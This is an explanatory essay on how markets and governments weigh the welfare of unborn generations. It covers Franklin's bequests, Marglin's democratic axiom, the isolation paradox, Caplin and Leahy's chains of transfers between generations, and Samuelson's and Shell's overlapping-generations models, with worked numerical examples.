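Trustees hold property that they must use for the people or purposes the donor has specified, and those people need not exist yet. Broome's imaginary trust borrows against the earnings of future generations, whereas a real trust usually begins with a living person's money.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions for the next two hundred years. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships, and the borrowers were to repay it over ten years. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. He expected that remainder to grow to £4,061,000.

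By 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin's forecast came to about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, so Boston reached roughly a quarter of it and Philadelphia about an eighth, even before adjusting for inflation. Some borrowers failed to repay, and demand for the loans fell as apprenticeship declined.

The bequests show that someone can set money aside for people born two centuries later and that much of it can reach them. But Franklin chose the amount, £1,000, based on his own wealth and wishes, and he chose loans to craftsmen because they suited the cities he knew. If the Bostonians of 1990 had needed twice as much help, he would have left the same amount unless he had foreseen their need and cared about it.

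The law limits such gifts too. The traditional English rule against perpetuities required a private trust to settle who would own its property within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Charitable trusts could last indefinitely, and many American states have since relaxed the rule for private ones. When the banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune to grow untouched during the lives of his sons and grandsons. Parliament responded in 1800 by limiting how long a fortune could accumulate this way.

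A donor can also buy the thing she wants to preserve. Smith describes how Rosalie Edge bought a ridge in Pennsylvania where hunters had been shooting thousands of hawks, and closed it to them. The government was then paying bounties for dead hawks, so she could not have won a vote. But she had to be able to afford the ridge. In a contrasting case from the philosopher Mark Sagoff, developers would pay over $100,000 an acre for dunes near Los Angeles where a rare butterfly lives. Anderson and Leal (1998), in *Free Market Environmentalism*, reply that if developers outbid environmentalists, this shows which use people value more. That reply is much weaker if many of the people who would have enjoyed the butterfly have not been born, because only living donors and speculators can bid on their behalf.

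### Goods nobody owns and people nobody cares for

Resale works only for things that people can own and sell. Stroup calls for "3-D" property rights that are clearly defined, easily defended and divestible (sellable). Plantico gives examples of things that are hard to own in this way. Nobody can fence off a share of the atmosphere. Someone can own a wetland, but it stores floodwater and cleans rivers for people downstream, who do not pay the owner. A buyer will therefore pay nothing extra for those services, and the owner may gain by draining the land for houses. Anderson and Leal concede that some water pollution and scenic views may also remain unowned, though they doubt that governments would manage them better.

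Technology can extend ownership. Barbed wire made it cheap to mark and defend land in the American West. In Utah, scientists added a chemical tracer to a power station's smoke and found that the smoke was contributing to haze in a national park hundreds of miles away. But better tracing helps the market only if the pollution will damage property that someone owns.

Suppose the leak in year 150 will destroy a fishery that would otherwise earn its owner $1 million a year forever. If she and her buyers know this, then at a 2% interest rate the fishing rights lose about $2.6 million of their value today. This gives her a reason to bargain with the waste company now or, if the law allows it, to sue. At 5%, she loses only about $13,000 and may not bother.

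If the leak makes people ill instead, nobody alive owns an asset whose price includes their health. Land near the store may lose value if buyers expect later residents to avoid it, but the fall in price measures how much less those residents would pay to live there. That fall can be small even if the illness is terrible, particularly if the residents are poor or cannot move away. Resale also cannot carry losses into today's prices from a time when there are no buyers, such as after human extinction. Parents and donors can take account of suffering that no buyer would pay to prevent, but only if they know about it and care about the people who will suffer it.

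## The case that only living people's wishes should count

The economist Stephen Marglin accepted that unborn people have no voice in the market but did not think this was a fault. In *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963), he wrote that a government's measure of social welfare should reflect "only the preferences of present individuals". He considered this an axiom of democracy, since a government is responsible to its citizens and people who do not exist yet are not citizens. On this view, living people's concern for later generations counts like any other wish, but giving those generations any more weight would mean overruling the voters.

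Marglin can accept every premise of the argument that market figures leave out unborn people's welfare. But he also thought the market interest rate was the wrong rate for public projects, because it does not even reflect what living people want for later generations.

### Citizens and trustees

Marglin rejected the view of Pigou, who in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) called government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". Pigou thought market prices were usually a fair guide to what satisfies people, but he made an exception for choices between present and future. He argued that people discount their own later satisfactions for no good reason and prefer themselves to their descendants. In his view, they therefore save too little, favour investments that pay quickly, and use up natural resources in ways that destroy more than they gain. He concluded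 that the state had a duty to protect those resources, by law if necessary. According to Robinson, Marglin called this attitude "authoritarian".

Pigou's view was the older one. Jeremy Bentham and David Hume, whom Robinson describes as the founders of utilitarian social theory, noticed that people prefer near pleasures to distant ones and thought governments exist partly to correct this. In the 1930s and 1940s, most English-speaking economists stopped comparing how well off different people were and began judging policies by what people preferred. By that standard, the right discount rate for public projects was the one most living people wanted. In 1957 Otto Eckstein presented this as a direct application of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should decide.

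John Rawls did not think democracy required anyone to defer to those preferences. A citizen can accept that a vote settles a policy and still think the policy unjust. Rawls thought public decisions about saving were especially open to question, because the people they may injure are absent. Robinson adds that respect for personal freedom does not support Marglin much either, because it entitles people to make their own choices, even bad ones, but a choice about nuclear waste mostly affects others.

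One practical argument for Marglin's view is that a government claiming to act for unborn people is hard to hold to account, because they cannot complain about what it does. Living voters can correct a government that misreads their wishes.

Broome takes no side on what governments are for. He separates what a government ought to do from which action would have the best results. A government might have a duty to do what its voters want even when the results are worse. Suppose a large majority would choose the cheaper waste store that will leak in year 150. On Marglin's view, the government should build it. But the votes do not make the leak less harmful, and an official who reported that the cheaper store had better results would be wrong.

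Generations overlap, so present and future citizens are also harder to separate than the axiom suggests. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, applies this point to pure time preference. At 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, a policy that discounts well-being gives the lifetime of a woman of fifty about twice the weight of her daughter's and four times the weight of her granddaughter's, though all three may be alive today. A government that considered only the living would therefore still have to decide whether older citizens' lives should count for more than younger ones'. The overlap argument does not cover the victims of a leak in year 150, whom no child alive today is likely to meet.

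### The isolation paradox

Eckstein and Marglin held that people want a lower discount rate for public projects than they use in private decisions. Marglin and the economist Amartya Sen, who named the isolation paradox in 1961, showed that this can be consistent, because someone with a single set of preferences can refuse to save more on her own and still vote for a law that makes everyone save more.

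Suppose Ann lives in a town with 100 other adults, and each adult has one child. Each adult can spend $100 now or invest it so that their own child receives $200 in thirty years. Ann values a dollar for her child as much as 40 cents for herself, and a dollar for any other adult or their child as much as one cent for herself.

If Ann invests, she gives up $100 and values her child's $200 at $80, so she loses $20. If her neighbour Ben invests, she counts his lost $100 as a loss of $1 and his child's $200 as a gain of $2, so she gains $1. If all 100 neighbours invest, she gains $100. The table shows how much better or worse off Ann considers herself than if nobody invested.

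| | The other 100 do not invest | The other 100 invest |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not invest | $0 | +$100 |
| Ann invests | −$20 | +$80 |

Ann is $20 better off if she does not invest, whatever the others do. Her neighbours have the same preferences, so nobody invests and everyone ends up with $0. A law that made them all invest would give each of them $80, so Ann would vote for it, though she would also evade it if she could.

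The gap between the two choices follows from the weights. Let h be the weight Ann puts on a dollar for her own child, n the weight on a dollar for another adult, m the weight on a dollar for another adult's child, and N the number of other adults. An investment returns R dollars to the investor's child for each dollar put in. Ann will invest alone only if

h × R > 1

She will vote for everyone to invest if

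(h + N × m) × R > 1 + N × n

With the figures above, Ann needs a return of more than $2.50 on each dollar when she acts alone, but only 2/1.4, or about $1.43, when she votes. Over thirty years, that is 3.1% and 1.2% a year. If everyone saves until the last dollar is only just worth saving, the market interest rate will settle at 3.1%, although every citizen would accept a project that paid 1.3%.

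Taxes can widen the gap. If the state takes a quarter of the return on Ann's saving and spends it on other people's children, she needs about $3.31 before she will invest alone. The return she needs as a voter stays the same, because her child receives as much from her neighbours' taxes as it loses to hers.

This is why Marglin rejected the market rate even though he gave unborn people no weight of their own. Ann's child matters in the example only because Ann and her neighbours care about it, but the market rate reflects Ann's concern and not her neighbours'. The paradox also weakens the claim that parents already represent later generations through the market. Even if every parent saves as she wishes for her own children, total saving can be lower than every parent wants.

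The result depends on why Ann cares about Ben's child. Suppose she cares about Ben, and about his child only because Ben does. He values a dollar for his child at 40 cents, and she values a dollar for him at one cent, so she values a dollar for his child at 0.4 cents (m = 0.004). The return she needs as a voter then rises to $2.50, the same as when she acts alone, and the paradox disappears. *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje 2022) states that, in general, the paradox arises only if people favour the present over the next generation more strongly within their own family than among other families.

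Nesje also extended the analysis from two periods to an endless series of generations. In his model, each generation saves only for its own children but cares about other people's children too. Suppose people put 60% of the weight on their own consumption, 30% on their own children's welfare and 10% on the welfare of other families' children. If all families could agree on a rate, each would save 40% of its wealth. Acting separately, they save about 31% if there are two families, and almost exactly 30% if there are very many. With two families, the extra percentage point arises because one parent, Ann, cares about the other family's child, who will in turn care about Ann's grandchild. This effect nearly vanishes in a large population, because any one stranger's child will care very little about Ann's grandchild.

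To illustrate the possible effect on policy, Nesje started from the 1.5% annual rate of pure time preference that William Nordhaus had inferred from market returns in his later work on climate change. If people's concern for later generations is 10% greater than their saving implies, the rate falls to 1.2%. If it is 20% greater, the rate falls to 0.9%, and well-being a century from now counts for 81% more than at Nordhaus's rate. The 10% and 20% are only illustrations, since economists cannot infer the true figure from private saving, which leaves out this extra concern.

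### When confidence is enough

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) distinguished the isolation paradox from what he called the assurance problem. Suppose Ann would be ashamed to stay out if everyone else had invested, and counts the shame as a loss of $30. Staying out while the others invest is now worth $70 to her instead of $100, so she would join them and gain $80. She would still not invest alone, because she would lose $20 and nobody would expect it of her.

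In that case, the town does not need to force anyone, because people will invest willingly if they are confident that the others will too. In the isolation paradox, Ann gains $20 by staying out even when she is certain that everyone else will invest. A public pledge might solve the assurance problem, but the isolation paradox requires a tax or some other rule that people cannot escape. A binding vote would solve both, which may be why groups in one laboratory experiment left more for later groups when everyone had to follow the result of a vote.

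### Families that save less when the state saves more

Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, assumed the same pattern of concern for later generations as earlier writers but drew a different conclusion about public projects. In their three-period model of a whole economy, the government should discount these projects at the market rate whether or not the isolation paradox holds, provided nothing else distorts the market.

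A result of this kind depends on families remaining free to change their saving when the state acts. Suppose every family in Ann's town already saves for its child, and each dollar saved grows to $2.50 over thirty years at the market return. The state now taxes each adult $100 and pays each child $200 thirty years later. As in Barro's account of government debt, Ann offsets the payment to her child, here by saving $80 less, since $80 would have grown to $200. But she has paid $100 in tax, so she is $20 poorer and her child is no richer, and the same is true of every other family.

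If the project had paid each child $260, Ann could have saved $104 less, which is more than the tax. A public project therefore helps these families only if it pays more than the market. They would still gain from an agreement to save more in total, so the isolation paradox remains, but a low-return project does not provide one. To raise total saving, the state would have to subsidise saving or regulate how much each family leaves to its children.

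Like Barro's argument, this one fails when parents were already leaving nothing, as in the table. A public project would then move wealth to the children, and the lower rate could be right. A parent is also unlikely to save less because a sound waste store will protect strangers in 150 years. Nesje acknowledges that his calculation of lower rates leaves out any fall in private saving.

### Counting the child twice

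Marglin counts a child's welfare only as something that living people care about. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, examine what happens if a government also counts it directly. In the simplest case, with one parent and one child, Barro's formula for the parent's welfare becomes

V₀ = u(c₀) + δ × u(c₁)

Here δ replaces a as the weight on the child's well-being, and is not the yearly rate in the Ramsey rule. The child's own welfare is u(c₁). If the government adds it to the parent's with a weight of μ (mu), total welfare is

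W = V₀ + μ × u(c₁) = u(c₀) + (δ + μ) × u(c₁)

The child's well-being now counts twice, once through the parent's concern and once in its own right, so its weight is δ + μ instead of δ.

A lower discount rate follows. For a parent saving for her child, the saver's condition is

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × δ × u′(c₁)

The government approves a project that pays the child R dollars for each dollar the parent gives up if

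R × (δ + μ) × u′(c₁) > u′(c₀)

Replacing u′(c₀) with its value from the parent's condition gives

R > (1 + r) × δ / (δ + μ)

The fraction is less than one whenever μ is above zero, so the government will accept a return below the market's. Suppose δ is 0.5, μ is 0.1, and parent and child consume the same amount. Over thirty years, the market returns $2 for each dollar invested, or 2.3% a year, while the government requires only $1.67, or 1.7% a year. If μ is zero, the government counts only the living, which is Marglin's position. If μ is 0.5, the government counts the child as much as the parent and applies no discount.

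Small direct weights have a larger effect over several generations. Suppose the government gives a direct weight of 0.1 to the children, 0.06 to the grandchildren, and 40% less to each later generation than to the one before. Together with the parents' own concern, this makes each generation's total weight 0.6 times that of the previous one, instead of 0.5 times. Someone born in 150 years, five generations from now, then counts for about 8% as much as the first parent, compared with 3% when only the parent's wishes count.

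Some economists object that adding a parent's concern for her child to the child's own welfare counts the same thing twice. If Ann wants her daughter to be well because that is good for her daughter, they argue, Ann's wish is a judgement about something the sum already includes. Leaving out the parent's concern reduces the child's weight from δ + μ to μ, the weight the child gets in its own right. With μ at 0.1, the government would care less about children than their parents do and would demand a return well above the market's. But someone who rejects double counting and thinks everyone's well-being matters equally would set μ at 1, which removes the discount entirely. So even without double counting, the discount rate depends on μ.

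Farhi and Werning, whose main subject was inequality, model families in which only the parents know how urgently they need to spend. Any scheme to help those in urgent need must therefore discourage others from pretending to need help, and it can do so by giving people who claim help more now and their descendants less. If the government counts only the first generation's wishes, the most efficient scheme keeps adding to these differences, so inequality grows without limit and consumption falls towards zero in almost every family. The first generation would choose this scheme, so someone who accepts Marglin's axiom has no grounds to object on behalf of later generations.

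If the government gives later generations even a little direct weight, a family's consumption tends to return towards the average after good or bad luck, and no family stays in misery for ever. Farhi and Werning (2005) found in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* that a government could achieve this by combining an income tax with an estate tax that falls more heavily on bequests from fortunate parents.

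Counting children directly may still not justify public projects that return less than the market. Caplin and Leahy (2023) argue in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* that a government could help the children at lower cost by transferring money to them from their parents once both are alive.

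## The case that market rates are the right test even so

Caplin and Leahy accept that unborn people are missing from the market and that including them would tend to lower the average discount rate. They still think a government should normally reject a public project that returns less than the market, however much weight the government gives to later generations. They argue that people alive today could do more for the same unborn people by making the same sacrifice in another way.

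The argument for using market rates is based on opportunity cost, which is what a resource would have earned in its best alternative use. Cowen (2007) notes in *Caring about the Distant Future* that money spent on a public project gives up the market return whether or not anyone is impatient. The market rate therefore helps compare two ways of spending the same money on future people. Someone can use it for this comparison and still deny that it measures how much those people's welfare matters.

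### Missing borrowers and missing generations

The market interest rate also leaves out some living people. Suppose a student has $10,000 to live on this year, expects $20,000 next year, and cannot get a bank loan. If an extra dollar does her half as much good when she has twice as much to spend, she would give up a dollar today only for at least $2 next year. Savers in the same economy accept $1.05, and since only they trade, the market rate is 5%. The average rate that everyone, including the student, would require is higher.

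Counting unborn people would lower the average discount rate, because they have no direct use for goods today. Caplin and Leahy conclude that counting the missing borrowers tends to push the average above the market rate, while counting future generations tends to push it below. So a market's interest rate is not necessarily too high just because the market leaves people out.

They also do not think a government should simply use the average. Suppose the market rate is 5%, and a project costs $100 and returns $110 next year. Taxing the student $100 to fund it would do her more harm than the $110 would do her good. The government can instead borrow the $100 from savers, repay them $105 and give her the remaining $5. If the project returned only $103, the return would not cover the repayment. The market rate therefore shows which projects can help everyone, even though the student had no part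 in setting it.

### Three payments over sixty years

Caplin and Leahy apply the same reasoning to unborn people. Suppose a public project costs people alive today $100 and pays $400 to people alive in sixty years. At a market rate of 3%, $100 would grow to about $589 in that time. A government that cares a lot about later people might still approve the project, because $400 may do them more good than $100 would do for people today.

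The alternative is a chain of transfers, a series of payments between generations alive at the same time that moves wealth to or from people far in the future. Ann is a young adult today. Ben, Cleo and Dan will become adults in 20, 40 and 60 years, and each of them will still be alive when the next one does. The government cancels the project and arranges these payments instead:

| Year | Who pays | Who receives | Payment |
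|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ann | Ben | $181 |
| 40 | Ben | Cleo | $326 |
| 60 | Cleo | Dan | $589 |

If Ann instead invests the $100 she would have paid for the project at 3%, she has $181 to give Ben in year 20. The chain costs her the same as the project would have. Ben invests the $181 at the same rate and gives Cleo the resulting $326 in year 40, which leaves him no better or worse off. Cleo does the same for Dan, who receives $589 in year 60. That is $189 more than the project would have paid him, because the private investments earned 3% a year for sixty years, while the project would have earned about 2.3%.

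The chain is not a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, because it makes Ann worse off. It appeals only to a government that is willing to help Dan at her expense, and such a government can help him more through the chain.

A project that returns more than the market rate can benefit everyone. Suppose it costs $100 and pays $700 in year 60. The government borrows the $100 from Ann. In year 20 it borrows $181 from Ben to repay her with interest, and in year 40 it borrows $326 from Cleo to repay him. When the project pays out, the government repays Cleo $589 and has $111 left for Dan. The young pay the old, but they all lend willingly, and the government only has to sell ordinary bonds and refinance them. If the project paid only $400, the government would be $189 short in year 60, and someone would have to bear the loss.

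### Parents who already care about their children

Farhi and Werning's case for counting a child's welfare directly uses a model where parent and child are never alive together. Caplin and Leahy let their lives overlap. In the earlier example, the market returned $2 for each dollar over thirty years, while the government was satisfied with $1.67. The government would therefore approve a project that took $100 from a mother and paid her child $180.

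But the government could wait thirty years and have the mother give her child $180 then. She would need to set aside only $90 today, so she would be $10 better off than with the project, and her child would have just as much. Her love for the child does not affect this comparison, because she can earn the market return on the money until she hands it over.

She might respond by leaving her child less, as in Barro's account of government debt, but she could do that after the public project too. Caplin and Leahy add that children who care about their parents might return some of the money.

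### Less for the elderly

Caplin and Leahy credit the idea to Calvo and Obstfeld's *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988), which studies a government that wants to maximize a weighted total of well-being across generations. With suitable weights, the government can decide separately how much society should consume at each date and how to share that consumption among the people then alive. If it has enough kinds of lump-sum taxes and payments (fixed amounts that people cannot change by working or saving less), it can reach the result it wants through the market.

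Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, worked out what this sharing would mean for old people. Let R be the number of dollars a person would need at 80 to give up one dollar at 20. Let M be the number of dollars for a 20-year-old that the government values as much as one dollar for an 80-year-old. A dollar for an 80-year-old today is then worth M dollars for a 20-year-old today, which is worth M × R dollars for that same person at 80. So if s is the discount that the government applies over sixty years to the consumption of 80-year-olds,

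1 + s = M × R

People who can save at 3% will adjust their saving until a dollar at age 20 is worth as much to them as $5.89 at age 80. If the government wants a dollar for an 80-year-old in sixty years to count as much as a dollar for an 80-year-old today, it must value about $17 for a 20-year-old today as much as $100 for an 80-year-old today.

A government with that view has a reason to move money from the old to the young. As it does, the old become poorer and M rises. When M reaches 1, the government gains nothing by moving more money, and 1 + s equals R, so its discount rate is the same as the market's. Both rates may have changed by then, since the payments alter what people save and consume.

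Eden's example combines the 6% rate that Nordhaus took from returns on capital with the 1.5% rate that Stern recommended. A government that used Stern's rate in an economy with Nordhaus's return would have to prefer giving $6 to a 20-year-old over giving $100 to an 80-year-old. The $6 is Eden's approximation, and exact arithmetic gives about $7.40. The government could treat the two ages equally today and still apply 1.5% over 120 years, but in sixty years' time it would have to favour the young far more, preferring $1 for a 20-year-old to $100 for an 80-year-old.

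She also calculated how a government would divide consumption if it counted every generation equally and people discounted their own later well-being at 4% a year. With η equal to 1, 80-year-olds would consume about a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. Judged at the start of life, each later person would gain from consuming more when young and less when old. Only those already old would lose from this change. In a version with climate change, the elderly would consume more than under a less patient government only after about 800 years.

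The Crooked Timber post argues that discounting later generations is unfair to younger people who are already alive. Eden finds that not discounting later generations can disadvantage the old if people prefer to consume early. If people discount their own future consumption, no single rule can treat all ages alike, treat all birth dates alike and respect people's saving choices. A government can favour the young, discount later generations, override people's saving choices, or use different principles for pensions and climate policy.

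This challenges anyone who wants a very low discount rate for public projects but would not take money from pensioners to give to the young. They may have a good answer, though, because Eden deliberately leaves out promises that governments have already made to older people. If a government has to honour those promises, a low-return project may be the best remaining way to help later generations.

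### Where the chain can break

Each payment requires two generations to be alive together, so the chain of payments can reach people in year 150 only if every generation in between passes the money on. It fails if humanity dies out first. The direction of the payments also depends on the interest rate. If the rate always stayed below the economy's growth rate, every generation could gain by paying the old when young and receiving a larger payment when old. Caplin and Leahy say that even then a government should approve projects that return more than the market rate.

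They also assume that payments waste nothing, but taxes discourage work and cost money to collect. If each of the three payments lost 10% on the way, Dan would receive about $430, still more than the project's $400. If each lost 15%, he would receive about $362. The chain does better than the project as long as each payment loses less than about 12%, or about 18% if the tax that pays for the project loses the same share. Caplin and Leahy accept that a low-return project may be better where payments are costly, and say that governments must compare the costs case by case.

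The $589 also depends on the project being small. If a government used chains like this one to move a large share of national income, the extra saving would lower the return on capital, and Dan would receive less. Assuming a small project is reasonable for one waste store but less so for a worldwide effort to limit climate change. Caplin and Leahy expect such an effort to affect interest rates through wealthy savers, but say economists know little about how.

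Their project is also certain to pay what it promises. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) explains that the right market rate for a risky project depends on how the economy is doing when the project pays. A project that pays most when the economy does badly works as insurance, so its rate should be lower than a safe project's. A project that pays most in good times should have a higher rate. American guidance from 2003 used 3%, based on safe government debt, and 7%, based on riskier capital. After sixty years, a $100 project would need to return $589 at the lower rate and about $5,800 at the higher one. Telling an official to use the market rate therefore gives her little guidance unless she knows which one to use.

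The assumption that governments will keep to the plan is the hardest to accept. In year 40, Ben must give up $326, and Dan may not have been born yet. If Ben's generation votes to cancel the payment, Ben keeps the money and neither Cleo nor Dan receives anything. A later government would find it harder to take back the benefits of a nuclear waste store that is already sound. Caplin and Leahy acknowledge that a government might build a low-return project to lock in a transfer that it could not otherwise guarantee. They suggest that this problem may be small, because later generations should welcome policies meant to benefit them. That is true of Dan, but once Ben has been paid, he gains by cancelling the payment he owes.

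A government can abandon the plan even if its aims never change. In *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (1985), Calvo and Obstfeld give the example of a government that discounts living people's well-being back to today, but unborn people's well-being back to their birth. Its plan therefore gives little weight to the old age of someone not yet born. Once she is old, the government measures her well-being from the present, gives it more weight and wants to spend more on her than it had planned. To avoid this, it must discount everyone's well-being back to their birth, even for people who are already old. Calvo and Obstfeld admit that this may seem unnatural.

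They also found that the payments must generally vary with age. If a government can only tax or pay everyone alive the same amount, its best plan may again be one it will later want to change. Real governments often move money in the opposite direction from Ann's payment to Ben. Cowen cites Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65, which he says benefits wealthy old people at the expense of future growth.

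### Compensation that nobody pays

Even a chain that would work perfectly helps Dan only if the government sets it up. Parfit raised this kind of objection to the opportunity-cost argument in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, and again with Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Suppose a policy will cause a child born in sixty years to have a genetic deformity, and $1 million would be fair compensation. At 3%, the government could cover this by investing about $170,000 today, whereas for a child born next year it would have to invest almost the full million. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate but no less bad, and the lower cost is irrelevant if nobody sets the money aside. Parfit notes that compensation may be impossible anyway, because nobody may be able to tell which deformities the policy caused.

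Many cost-benefit analyses nevertheless test only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Millner and Heal point out that the payments "need not actually occur" and are almost always infeasible. The company in the earlier example saves $100 million by choosing a waste store that will leak in year 150. Invested at 3%, that saving could grow to about $8.4 billion by then, so the cheaper store passes the test if the leak does $5 billion worth of damage. But the owners may spend the $100 million, and then the victims get no compensation.

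The same is true of Dan. Caplin and Leahy show that a government does better by rejecting the low-return project and starting the chain, but if it only rejects the project, Dan receives nothing instead of $400. Their advice to approve projects that beat the market is easier to follow, because governments already sell and refinance bonds.

Money may also fail to replace what people have lost. In *Climate Change and Future Generations*, Revesz and Shahabian (2011) object that the opportunity-cost argument generally ignores irreversible damage and the higher cost of limiting climate change later. The argument also leaves open whether other goods can make up for what climate change destroys. If they can't, a larger payment in sixty years may be worth less to Dan than preventing the damage now.

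### A person's later selves

Caplin and Leahy allow an exception to their rule, but it concerns people already alive. In *The Social Discount Rate* (2000), they argued that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening. If people instead kept the priorities of their younger selves for life, a thirty-year-old would care more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could eat today.

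Suppose that at both thirty and sixty, Ann gives her well-being at the other age half the weight of her present well-being. If she consumes the same amount at both ages, then at thirty she needs $2 at sixty to give up a dollar. At sixty, she would have wanted her younger self to give up that dollar for anything over 50 cents. But only her younger self could make the trade, so the market rate reflects only her view at thirty. Caplin and Leahy call a policy that considers only this view a "dictatorship of the present".

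If a government gave Ann's view at sixty a fifth of the weight of her view at thirty, it would require about $1.57, or 1.5% a year, instead of the market's $2, or 2.3%. With equal weights, it would not discount at all. A chain of transfers cannot help, because Ann at thirty and Ann at sixty are never alive at the same time. The only way to make her better off at sixty is to save and invest earlier, at her younger self's expense.

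This still may not justify a project that pays $160 at sixty for each $100 she gives up at thirty. If the government can make her save the $100 at the market return instead, she will have $200 at sixty. The exception is more convincing when the government cannot raise her saving directly, or when the project provides something she cannot buy for herself, such as cleaner air.

Caplin and Leahy also think that a wish to be remembered could justify accepting a lower return. If Ann gets $20 worth of satisfaction from believing that later people will honour her for a park, a $100 park effectively costs her $80, so it would need to return about $471 in sixty years instead of $589. But her satisfaction depends only on what she believes while she is alive, and later generations may not think well of the park.

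## Is the trouble absence, lack of property or lack of insurance?

Both sides accept that unborn people cannot trade, and three separate obstacles prevent it. Unborn people are absent when today's buyers and sellers meet, they own nothing to offer, and by the time they are born, it is too late to insure against anything that has already happened. Economists have built models that remove one obstacle at a time, which helps to separate their effects.

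### Everyone in one market

In *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, Samuelson (1958) studied an economy whose generations cannot repay each other. He used what economists now call an overlapping generations model, in which people are born and die at different dates, so they can trade only with others alive at the same time.

In a simplified version, people live for two periods. Each grows 75 units of food when young and 25 when old, and the food cannot be stored. With the tastes of the patient saver, everyone would rather have 50 in each period. A young woman would give up food now for food later, but nobody can trade with her. The old would like her food but will be dead when repayment is due, and next period's young do not exist yet.

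Now suppose that every young person gives 25 units to an old one. Everyone born from then on has 50 units in each period, and those who are old when the transfers begin receive 25 extra units without having given any. This is a Pareto improvement. Samuelson suggested that money could bring about these transfers. The old buy food with pieces of paper, which the young accept because they expect the next generation to accept them too.

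In *Notes on the Economics of Infinity* (1971), the economist Karl Shell imagined that everyone who will ever live could trade in a single market, and he found that the market still failed in the same way. Until then, according to Shell, the usual explanation for the failure was that people with different birth dates cannot meet.

In the example, let food cost 1 per unit in the first period, and let the price triple every period after that. Someone born in the first period owns food worth 75 + 3 × 25 = 150. She spends half of this on each period of her life, which buys exactly what she already has, 75 units when young and 25 when old. Everyone else is in the same position, so nobody trades. In *An Interview with Karl Shell* (Spear and Wright 2001), Shell imagines a meeting between George Washington and Buck Rogers, a comic-strip hero of the 25th century. They would not trade, because neither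 owns anything the other wants.

The first welfare theorem does not rule this out, because its proof requires everyone's goods to have a finite total value. Here the food of all periods is worth 100 + 300 + 900 + …, which has no finite total. Shell attributes the problem to a "double infinity" of people and dated goods. He compares it to the mathematician David Hilbert's imaginary hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, all occupied, but can take another guest if every guest moves one room along. Similarly, the first old people can have extra food because there is always another generation to repay the one before it for its gift.

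If everyone knew which generation would be the last, its members would give 25 units and get nothing back, so the custom would no longer be a Pareto improvement. If the end is uncertain, a young person with these tastes still expects to gain from the custom as long as the chance that no generation follows hers is below about 41%.

The problem also disappears if people grow 25 units when young and 75 when old. The price of food then falls by two thirds each period, the total is finite, and no Pareto improvement is possible. The economy does not grow in either case, but the interest rate is −67% a period in the first and 200% in this one. The inefficiency arises when the interest rate is below the growth rate. *Dynamic Efficiency and Inefficiency in a Class of Overlapping-Generations Economies* (Hellwig, 2024) extends this kind of test to economies with several risky assets.

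Broome and Wolf think markets leave too little for later people. Samuelson's problem is a different one, which appears when interest rates are very low, and solving it starts with a gift to people who are already old. Some economists describe Shell's result as "missing markets at infinity", but no particular unborn person could fix the problem by being present to trade.

Shell assumes that people foresee all prices, that they can borrow and lend freely during their lives, and that every good has an owner. Under those assumptions, later people's demand already affects today's prices through resale. Broome's trust would then change nothing if it only spent future people's own earnings on things they would have bought later anyway.

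The leaking waste store does not fit those assumptions. Its victims want a sound store, which the company could provide today. Nobody born in between can sell it to them, because once the store is built the victims have no reason to pay for it. The cheaper site saves the company $100 million, which at 2% would grow to about $1.95 billion in year 150. Ten million victims could match this by paying $195 each. At 5%, they would have to pay about $15,000 each. If they could meet the company today, they might well pay for the sound store, though it is far from obvious that they should have to.

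### Property for people not yet born

Who should pay depends on who owns what. If the law gave later people a right to be safe from leaks, the company would have to buy their consent, and they would owe it nothing. Markets can work smoothly whether or not the law grants that right.

*Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity* (Norgaard, 1991) illustrates this with two countries with the same land, machines and education. In one, people own roughly equal shares of these resources, and farms and factories supply rice, chicken and bicycles for everyone. In the other, a few people own most of the resources, which go into beans for the poor and beef and cars for the rich. Both economies are efficient, although their outputs and prices differ.

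Howarth and Norgaard applied the same reasoning to generations in *Intergenerational Resource Rights, Efficiency, and Social Optimality* (1990). They divided the rights to a natural resource between earlier and later generations in different ways. Each division led to a different efficient rate of using up the resource.

They extended this to a whole economy in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Social Discount Rate* (1992). The economy lasts three periods and has two generations. The first lives in periods 1 and 2, and the second in periods 2 and 3. Firms make goods from labour, capital and a resource that runs out. The second generation starts with no capital, but in period 2 the government can transfer goods to it from the first. A person's welfare is 4 plus the natural logarithms of her consumption in the two periods of her life.

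| | No transfer | Transfer that makes welfare equal | Transfer that maximizes total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods transferred per person | 0 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Welfare of the first generation | 4.94 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| Welfare of the second generation | 2.19 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Interest rate in period 2 | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| Interest rate in period 3 | 65% | 37% | 33% |
| Resource price in period 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
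| Resource price in period 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The transfer lowers interest rates because it increases saving. The first generation saves more in period 1 to make the payment, and the second saves more in period 2 because it has more to save. Capital becomes more plentiful, so an extra unit earns less. People also leave more than twice as much of the resource for the last period.

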